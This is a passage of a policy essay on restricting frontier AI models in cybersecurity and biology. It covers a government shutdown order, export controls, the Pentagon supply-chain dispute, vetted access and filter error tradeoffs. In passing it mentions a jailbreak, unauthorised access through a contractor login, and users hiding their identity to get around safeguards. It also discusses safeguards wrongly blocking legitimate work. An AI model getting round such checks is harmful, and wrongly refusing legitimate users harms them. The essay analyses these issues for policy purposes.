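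A published benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government fears most, so there is a case for some secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should be classified. But explaining how a model comes to be "covered" would not help anyone write an attack, and the article argues that the government should state openly which kinds of ability qualify, how strong the evidence must be and how the NSA's director decides.

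#### Whether developers became more cautious

Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Others feared that companies would strip out abilities that defenders rely on. The senators suggested that US developers were already overcorrecting, and mentioned that Hugging Face had needed to use a Chinese model after its break-in.

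Events since then are more encouraging, because Anthropic loosened its limits with Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 under the same administration that had shut its model down. Hugging Face's difficulty is also only weak evidence of overcorrection, since security professionals were already complaining about Fable 5's safeguards before the government intervened.

### Nationality rules and allied defenders

#### Whether using a model counts as an export

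The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in writing that it now needs a license for a particular export. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet covered foreign nationals from every country.

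US law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never receives its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so there may be no release. The Commerce Department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. However, the department's rules do not count possible access as a release. They also exempt compiled binaries from the deemed-export rule, even though an expert could work backward from them to the source code.

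Rozenshtein considers the government's position partly plausible because an answer that helps someone build an attack tool might count as controlled technology. That would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use by foreigners. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of US technology, which suggests its members doubted existing law went that far. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The government lifted the order a week later, so judges may never have to decide the question.

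#### Who lost access

The order covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, and any organization incorporated abroad. It therefore barred a hospital in Manchester and a German engineer at an American power company, however carefully Anthropic had vetted them. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, notes that Britain, like the United States, had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, but British defenders still lost access to it.

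They also had to wait longer for the stronger one. The government's partial restoration of access on June 26 covered American organizations, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating to bring back Project Glasswing's international partners.

Excluding allies weakens American security too, because Americans and their allies depend on the same software. The lead developer of curl lives in Sweden, but curl runs on computers everywhere. If a foreign maintainer can't use the best available model to find a flaw, the flaw stays unpatched for American users as well.

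Future orders of this kind would require developers to check passports. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies and their customers to consider how they would determine users' nationality. Such checks would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June. They would be less effective against attackers, who already buy stolen accounts. A vetting program that checks people's work and employers gives better evidence than a passport of whether they are defenders.

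#### Reactions abroad

Some people outside the United States concluded that they could no longer depend on American models. In *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, Kohli (2026), writing from India, said that a model businesses had built their work on had disappeared overnight. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a legal scholar writing from Grenoble, rejected the idea that Washington had deliberately used a kill switch against Europe or any other ally.

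Christakis is probably right about the intention, since the order disabled the model for Americans too. But a hospital planning its defenses has to consider whether the model could become unavailable during an emergency, whatever the reason. The senators warned that customers would hedge by adopting Chinese models, and that the administration's unpredictability gave them more reason to. An organization that keeps an open-weight model ready, as SANS recommended after the Hugging Face incident, has some protection against both government orders and refusals.

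### The precedent of the Wassenaar rules

Governments had already tried to control hacking tools through export law. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013, its members added rules on "intrusion software", largely because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The members defined the term as software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections in order to take data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

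The members tried to spare security researchers by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled. They controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate it, and the technology used to develop it. But "technology" includes technical knowledge. A researcher who reports a serious flaw to a foreign manufacturer may have to explain exactly how an attacker would defeat the product's protections, and that explanation could count as exporting the knowledge needed to develop intrusion software.

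Researchers objected strongly when the Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in May 2015. They feared they would need a license to report a flaw abroad, to send an attack sample to a colleague in another country while responding to a break-in, or even to discuss either with a foreign coworker in the same office. Applying for a license can take weeks, and an incident responder may have only hours. The department received more than 260 comments, nearly all of them critical, and withdrew the proposal to rethink it.

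In December 2017, the Wassenaar members agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on technology. The first exemption covers information shared with the people who will fix a flaw or coordinate the repair, and the second covers information shared with those dealing with an attack. Moussouris, who later read Amazon's report, had helped the US delegation renegotiate the rules. The US version took effect in March 2022. It includes a broad license exception for security work, but the exception does not cover exports to embargoed countries or to anyone the exporter has reason to know will break into systems without permission.

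The June order repeated the mistake of 2013 because it had no exemption for people reporting a flaw or responding to a break-in. The Commerce Department could have modeled both exemptions on those already in its software rules.

The exemptions would need changes to work for AI. A researcher who emails a flaw report to a manufacturer knows their own purpose for sending it, and risks prosecution for lying about it. An AI developer can't verify the purpose of each request, so it would have to give the exemption to vetted users, such as members of an incident response team.

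Government rules may also be too slow for AI. The final American rules came more than eight years after the original agreement, while open-weight models have recently caught up with the best closed ones within months.

### The Defense Department's demand for fewer restrictions

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was over two limits in the company's policy for the department. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human control. These limits have little to do with hacking, and the policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

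#### From contract talks to blacklisting

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. In July, it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

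Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop its limits. If Anthropic refused, he said he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

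The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defense. On March 3, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Yet on March 4, the official whose memo had justified the designation emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

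#### Rulings under two laws

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin in California sided with the company in a preliminary ruling on March 26, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

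The final rulings also went different ways.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date and result | August 27, mostly for Anthropic | September 25, for the government, 2–1 |
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage or other subversion | Also covers someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product |
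| Free speech claim | Accepted, as unlawful retaliation | Rejected |

Lin found the government's case weak. Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests each new version before using it. The two prohibitions were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Lin also thought the government's behavior was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, since only days earlier Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using the model by April.

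According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court's majority held that a company "manipulates" a product by training it not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

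Every major AI company trains its models to decline some requests, so under the majority's reading of this law, each could in principle be a supply chain risk. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes as saying that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government would still have to show that removing a product was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was available, so a trained refusal would not be enough by itself.

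The two courts applied different definitions of a supply chain risk, so their rulings do not contradict each other on that point. But they disagree about retaliation. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court accepted that the department had acted for security reasons.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work. Other agencies may still use it, and contractors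 may use it in work for other customers.

#### Who may limit lawful use by the state

The government's main argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on.

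This uncertainty could matter during an attack, when a commander can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

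Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons is technical. The company said Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a person, much as a manufacturer might refuse to certify a part for a use it could not withstand. Its argument about surveillance is more political. Anthropic told the department that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, "all lawful uses" would include some that Congress never considered. The government could answer that Congress, not a supplier, should fill that gap.

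Anthropic also argued that the department could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth himself said there were many other vendors. This weakens the claim that Anthropic had a veto over military operations. One company's refusal barely constrains the state if a competitor sells an equally good model without the restriction. If every capable developer refused, their private policies would in effect restrict an elected government's lawful actions, and the accountability argument would be much stronger.

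Neither court decided whether a developer may impose such limits in general. Lin accepted that the department may choose its suppliers but objected to the punishment that went beyond that. The appeals court let the department exclude Anthropic but did not order the company to change its model. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, but he did not carry out the threat, which would have raised the question directly.

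#### A refusal at a public health agency

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Lin found that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked with the government to adapt it to the agency's work. Nothing suggested malice, or that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome.

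The incident is a clear case of general safeguards blocking people whose job is to protect public health, though it offers little evidence about sabotage. It also shows an easier way to resolve a conflict between a government and a developer. The agency had a legitimate need, and the developer changed the restrictions for that user without lifting them for everyone.

### Companies, governments or shared rules

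The administration wanted the military to have Claude without Anthropic's limits, and the public to have Fable 5 only with safeguards that officials trusted. A government can hold both positions without contradiction, but together they would let the executive branch decide what everyone else may use while accepting no limit from a developer on its own use.

Developers have the advantage of knowing their models. Anthropic was able to show within weeks that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's findings, and it recognized that the CDC needed different safeguards. But Anthropic profits from the models it evaluates, so it had an incentive to describe the jailbreak as minor. Leaving the choice entirely to companies would mean trusting each of them to withdraw a profitable model if it was dangerous.

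A government can act on secret intelligence about attackers and can bind all domestic developers at once. In June, however, the government used its power against only one company, without publishing evidence, while comparable models stayed on sale. The government is also a customer with its own interests. The Pentagon dispute gives other suppliers a reason to keep quiet when they disagree with officials about safety. If they do, the government would lose technical advice it needs.

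Both sides have endorsed parts of a shared system. Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Amodei had called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party two days before the shutdown, and Rozenshtein quotes his view that governments should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks. The June 2 order provides for government testing and early access for trusted defenders. But the two sides lack a public standard for using these powers and a way to contest a decision.

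Judging by the shutdown, such a standard should require officials, before restricting a model, to compare it with what attackers can already get and to give the developer a written finding and time to fix the problem. An emergency order could take effect at once but expire after a few days unless independent testers confirmed the danger. Vetted incident responders and people reporting flaws, including those in allied countries, should keep their access. Congress should limit the government's own use of models in a separate rule, because otherwise the executive would be setting limits on itself.

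Shared rules also have drawbacks. Large developers could shape them to burden smaller competitors, and American rules would not bind a Chinese company that publishes its weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, though better domestic regulation is possible. Legislation is also slow, but Congress could reduce that problem by writing the procedure into law and requiring an agency to set the technical threshold and review it every few months as open-weight models catch up.

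## Setting the restrictions in biology

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted biologists even more than security teams. It redirected almost every biology question, including routine ones from doctors and students, to a less capable model because it believed misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The steps for setting limits in cybersecurity also work in biology, but several facts differ, and not all of them favor tighter limits.

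### Who needs the models

Drug and vaccine developers have a lot to gain from models that can design molecules. Many drugs begin as binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target in the body or on a virus. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that outside laboratories tested binders designed by Mythos 5.1 for 12 targets, and that nearly half of them worked, compared with the usual 10–15%. On three targets, the model's binders attached ten times as strongly as the best entries in a public design competition. One of those targets was a protein of the Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects. However, a competitor had done about as well on that protein by targeting a different part of it. Molecular design is one of the subjects Anthropic blocks for ordinary Fable users.

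Public health agencies need to recognize outbreaks of new diseases. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* quotes a national commission's 2025 conclusion that the United States must detect and characterize the widest possible range of biological threats early. To characterize an unknown virus, scientists ask how it spreads and whether it evades immunity, and an attacker would want the same answers.

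Many of these defenders work outside the United States or outside universities. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, expects researchers, health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world to use its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a platform of data and AI tools.

### How biology differs from cybersecurity

#### Repairs take longer

A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Early access to a strong model also helps defenders less in biology. A software company can use the model to find and repair its own flaws before attackers get a similar one, but nobody can vaccinate a population in advance against every virus that someone might make.

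Many software repairs are slow too, which weakens the contrast. Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November, and some hospital equipment will never get a patch. Slow vaccine development is also a reason to give vaccine developers better tools, since each month they save during an outbreak could prevent many deaths.

#### Harm can spread without limit

The strongest argument for stricter limits in biology is that a contagious virus keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. Computer worms also copy themselves, but their victims can disconnect machines and restore files from backups. The argument applies only to agents that pass from person to person, which anthrax rarely does and toxins never do. Restrictions on toxicology therefore need a different justification, such as the number of people a single poisoning could kill.

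Even for contagious viruses, the size of the worst case does not settle how strict a filter should be. The strict filter in the earlier hypothetical example wrongly blocked 999 more legitimate requests for each additional malicious request it stopped. Suppose that a pandemic costs $10 trillion and that one missed malicious request has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing it:

$10 trillion ÷ 10 million = $1 million

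The strict filter is then worthwhile if the average wrongful block costs less than about $1,000. Blocking a patient's question about a blood test surely costs less than that. But suppose the blocked requests come from vaccine researchers, and each block has a one-in-a-billion chance of delaying a discovery that would have prevented such a pandemic. Each block would cost $10,000 on average, and the looser filter would be better.

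Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so a developer can justify almost any filter by choosing convenient estimates. A better reason for caution is that wrongly blocking a request is easier to correct than contributing to an outbreak. A blocked researcher can use a weaker model or apply for special access, but nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading.

#### Attackers need laboratories and materials

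An attacker can run a stolen exploit immediately, but someone with instructions for making a pathogen still has to obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and release the result. A model's answer alone therefore does less harm in biology. These steps also give other people a chance to intervene. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has helped develop a standard for telling these companies what an AI-designed sequence is meant to do.

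However, the barrier is shrinking. Anthropic points to cheaper DNA synthesis, standardized kits and easy access to basic laboratory equipment. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers lower barriers the most immediate risk, because chatbots and open-source tools can help people search the literature, reason through protocols and fix problems. This suggests restricting help with laboratory technique more tightly than general explanations, because a novice would struggle to get expert help elsewhere but can find general explanations in a textbook.

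Some government programs and research groups already have laboratories, so needing one does not stop them. For these users, a restriction matters only if the model adds to what their own scientists know.

#### Institutions already review research

Biology has a review system that computer security largely lacks. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes US rules from July 2026 on research that could make a biological agent more dangerous. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, and the government will no longer fund the dangerous kind. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must check all their proposed and ongoing work in the field against the policy, name a responsible official, and train researchers every year. An independent body reviews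 borderline projects.

In August, the National Institutes of Health also proposed strengthening the committees that oversee biosafety at research institutions. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend its guidelines beyond genetic engineering to all biohazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research.

A developer can use these reviews to vet scientists, which is a reason to loosen restrictions for those who have passed them. But CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* found that US oversight mainly covers federally funded research, so a careful startup with private funding may have no review to show. A committee also approves a project rather than each question a scientist later asks, so the developer still has to monitor use.

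#### What attackers can get elsewhere

The counterfactual test gives different results for different kinds of AI. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that is unavailable elsewhere, though its August announcement includes no numbers to support this. If Anthropic is right, restricting Fable 5 keeps significant help from attackers.

Biological design tools are specialized models that work with proteins or genetic sequences. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) pointed out that these tools need less computing power to train than large language models, and that developers often publish them as open source. Blocking molecular design in Fable may therefore have little effect on an expert who can run such tools unaided. It has more effect on someone who needs Fable to choose the tools, operate them and interpret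 the results.

### Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic blocked nearly all biology at launch because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. As in cybersecurity, this helped people in other fields at the expense of those in the restricted one.

In the following weeks, the company rewrote the rules that its classifier learns from, described harmless uses in detail and asked outside experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier. On August 7, it announced that the update had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Blocked requests now went to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

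The update mainly helped students, healthcare professionals and people with everyday health questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it described the figure as a fall in how often the classifiers blocked harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. On either reading, a virologist would have noticed little improvement, but the readings differ on how many of the original fallbacks could have come from research. If all fallbacks fell by 85% while research requests remained blocked, research accounted for at most 15% of the original fallbacks. If the figure covers only elementary questions, research could have accounted for any share.

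The August announcement does not give the rate of missed harmful requests before or after the update. It says only that Anthropic checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a smaller safety margin. Anthropic's account suggests that both contributed, since it says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones and now allows more of the requests that used to fall within the margin.

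Loosening the limits on health questions was still reasonable. A great many people ask about things like blood test results, and the answers give an attacker almost no help. The missing rate would matter much more if Anthropic opened virology to the public.

Anthropic kept the same restrictions on research biology for the next version, Mythos 5.1. Before releasing it in September, Anthropic had experts try to get dangerous help from the model and ran automated tests. It also held a planning exercise with PhD-level biologists and AI specialists to see whether the model could match human experts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk level in its safety policy.

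### Vetted access for life scientists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals a version of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to research and development. That version keeps its other safeguards, including those on hacking. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organizations. The program now also covers Opus and Sonnet models.

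Biologists had waited about three months since Fable 5's launch, and most were still waiting, whereas cybersecurity defenders had an approved group from the day Mythos Preview was announced.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a program for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers applicants' governance and safety, including their biosafety and security controls. It also acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

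Requiring users to get access through an institution makes more sense in biology than in cybersecurity, where Anthropic admits individuals to its lowest tier. Someone without a laboratory has less need for detailed help with experiments, and an institution can supply records of its safety reviews. But the requirement excludes computational biologists who work alone and never handle a pathogen. It could also exclude a small public health laboratory that has suitable staff but no contract with OpenAI.

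Approval for the biology program helps scientists only if the model then answers their requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested how often its safeguards interrupted attack exercises in different cyber tiers. A similar test with vaccine and surveillance tasks would show whether the biology program gives scientists what they need.

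### Managed access to biological tools and data

Other proposals apply the same idea to specialized tools and their training data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would base access on how dangerous a tool is, and it gives guidance on what makes a user legitimate and how to verify that. Low-risk tools could stay widely available, while users of riskier ones would face more checks. Providers could also oversee how people use their tools. Some of the hardest work remained after the framework was published. NTI said the following month that it still had to define clear risk tiers and build a platform to demonstrate the system.

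*Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows from the rules that banks use against money laundering. Its three "tiers" are successive checks on the same user:

| Check | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Identity | Verifies who the researcher is and which institution is accountable |
| Output screening | Compares each generated sequence with known ones and estimates what it would do |
| Monitoring over time | Looks for activity that does not fit the research the user declared |

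Each check covers a weakness in another. Even if a scientist answers an identity check honestly, it does not show whether their plans change later, and monitoring is less useful if nobody knows who the user is. Output screening may miss a design that does not resemble any known threat. Monitoring can also produce false alarms, because scientists often follow an unexpected result into work they did not declare.

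Another approach is to restrict data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) contrasts NTI's plan with a proposal in *Science* on governing biological data. Supporters of data limits want to sort pathogen data by how much it would contribute to dangerous AI abilities, and control only the most worrying data. They point to evidence that extra training on virus data made one model better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. That ability could help someone design a more dangerous virus, but vaccine makers also need it to prepare for new variants.

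Limits on data could work where limits on tools fail, because users can remove a public tool's safeguards but can't easily give it knowledge from data they don't have. The limits come too late for data that is already public, and they could slow research. Guerra, one of the RAND researchers behind Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), proposes large public projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access so that legitimate scientists can use the most sensitive datasets.

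An admission test can also be unfair to laboratories in poorer countries, where outbreaks may start, because those laboratories may lack the paperwork an American university has. NTI's *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* argues that balancing biosecurity with equitable access is feasible but will take effort. A provider could accept references from a health ministry or a known research partner, or run a risky tool for a laboratory and return only the results the laboratory needs.

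### The dispute over who judges research

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes five cases of what the company considered biological misuse and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Scientists disagreed about whether Anthropic should have intervened. All five cases involved older or smaller models than Fable and Mythos, so they do not directly test Fable 5's safeguards.

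In one case, a user wanted help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The mosquito-borne virus can cause months of severe pain. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that such research can be legitimate and lead to vaccines. Anthropic banned the accounts even though it was uncertain about the scientists' aims, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company did not accuse them of intending harm.

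Another researcher was planning work on bird flu that could have made the virus more dangerous to mammals. In *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson quotes Anthropic's judgment that Claude's help was "primarily clerical". By the counterfactual test, blocking that help probably denied the researcher little. The virologist Marc Eloit, formerly of the Institut Pasteur, said that in every case he had seen, scientists could have managed without AI. But he added that AI makes the methods accessible to more people.

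Scientists object partly to companies' authority over research. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson quotes one who feared that companies could decide which research was dangerous and "just shut it down". Anthropic has no duty to hear an appeal, and the staff who ban an account may know less about the virus than the person they ban. Kristian Andersen, an academic biologist, dismissed one of the projects as "just basic research".

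Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virus research, replies that academics have defended dangerous experiments before, and that the users in all five cases tried to conceal their identities and get around safeguards. The concealment is a good reason for suspicion, but hiding a location can be innocent, because scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve have to do it to use Claude for anything. Hiding the purpose of the research is harder to excuse.

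Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary biologist at MIT, says none of the cases is evidence of an imminent attack. But he worries about AI that speeds up advanced biology at a time when drug supply chains depend on foreign materials and the public trusts health agencies less.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, said the published details were not enough to establish whether the research was connected to a weapons program. He would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding source and other evidence about the country's weapons activity. A vetting program could collect most of this before granting access, which would be fairer to scientists than a ban based on their prompts. For American projects, the developer could also rely on the independent review that the July policy requires, so it would not have to decide alone which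 experiments are worth the risk.

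## Testing a policy against criteria

People often judge a safety policy by the failure they fear most. A strict filter looks sensible to someone worried about a pandemic but harmful to someone whose hospital was hacked last month. Setting criteria beforehand makes a policy's other failures harder to overlook. Each criterion below has a test that an outsider could run or ask a developer or government to run.

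| Criterion | Observable test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion to uplift | For each blocked activity, there is a dated comparison with the best tool attackers can get | Shared in principle, contested in application |
| Both errors measured | The developer publishes wrongful blocks and missed misuse for each task, and outsiders can check them | Measurement shared, publication contested |
| Reach | Small organizations use the access and repair something with it | Goal shared, method contested |
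| Leak resistance | In a surprise drill, staff find and cut off a misused account within a stated time | Shared |
| Notice | Every blocked test request produces a message | Widely shared since June 2026 |
| Appeal | A second reviewer gives written reasons by a fixed date | Contested |
| Consistency | Different developers treat the same applicant and requests alike | Contested |
| Confidentiality | Customers know what data leaves their network, who can read it and when it is deleted | Shared, limits contested |
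| Review | Each restriction has a review date and a trigger for earlier review | Shared |
| Accountability | Someone outside the deciding body can overturn its decision | Shared, choice of decision-maker contested |

### Reasons for the criteria

#### What to restrict, and for how long

Proportionality follows from the counterfactual test. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds the consequences of misuse and the user's need and responsibility to the criteria. A little help toward a catastrophe may deserve tighter limits than a lot of help toward petty fraud. The proposal also includes a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system, which supporters of wide release would dispute.

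The comparison has to be made task by task. HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* divides the work of models like Mythos into four tasks: finding flaws in isolated pieces of code, scanning large programs, building and checking chains of exploits, and carrying out a whole attack. It argues that open-weight models can already do the first three, or could with little extra work. The evidence on exploits is mixed, because GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on Chrome's engine while Kimi K3 did much worse. But if the argument is even partly right, a policy that limits all four tasks equally fails this criterion.

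Capabilities spread quickly, so restrictions need review dates. On June 22, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that models capable of serious hacking were only "months away" from broad availability, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. GLM-5.3 came out in August. OpenAI wants governments to strengthen rules as capabilities evolve, but reviews should also allow for loosening them.

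Campbell and colleagues propose measuring errors by recording how often a model refuses authorized users, how much the refusals affect their work, and whether the model responds properly to authorization. Developers could choose tests that make them look good, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Such an auditor could establish how Anthropic's 60% reduction in interventions affected defenders.

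#### Who gets access

Reach matters because attackers can choose the weakest target. In April, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued that help should not go only to "the Fortune 50" or companies that can afford it (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces, but it did not report how many were small. OpenAI wants defenders to use its $1 billion in support within six months, so by March 2027 it should be able to report how many hospitals and utilities made repairs.

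Price also limits who can use a model. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They want access programs to include cheaper models, which a hospital could afford to run continuously.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists ways vetted access can leak. Users may share credentials or fake an identity, and a provider can verify who someone is more easily than what they intend. BioTIER would keep restrictions on the most dangerous pathogens even for verified researchers, so that a stolen account gives access to less. TechRadar's *The waitlist is not the control* asks customers to trace every route into a model, including those used by support staff and contractors. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's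 login.

Inconsistent rules let attackers pick the most lenient provider. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that developers have no standard capability thresholds and that cloud providers verify customers inconsistently. But inconsistency sometimes helps defenders too, because a researcher whom one company wrongly rejects can try another. Under uniform rules, every company could wrongly reject the same researcher.

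#### How defenders are treated

A blocked user will know to look for another tool only if the block is visible. Anthropic accepted this when it gave up weakening its models without telling users. OpenAI also tells users when it limits their access or sends a request to a fallback model.

Appeals are much less developed. De Mooy (2026) proposes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that a developer facing a government restriction should get a written explanation, a path out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority. Defenders rejected by a developer have a similar need, but OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In a July forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user quoted support as saying that verification "does not support retries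 or appeals", but OpenAI now offers some applicants another attempt.

An appeal would have been useful when OpenAI removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its own verification process. OpenAI apologized and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but does not promise in its guide that a different person will review the new application.

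Confidentiality matters because an attacker could use a list of unrepaired flaws to break in. Logs can also reveal customers' identities and how staff connect to the network.

People disagree most about who should decide who gets access. Baker told Gold that OpenAI did not think it should be among "the sole determinants" of access. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic decided, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Government control does not remove the problem. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that decisions about access are moving out of open politics and into national security, where the public has less say. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* concludes that restricting advanced models does more harm than good in the long run, partly because it concentrates power.

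### Where the criteria conflict

#### Reach and leak resistance

Every organization admitted can prevent some intrusions but may also leak its access. Admitting it is worthwhile if:

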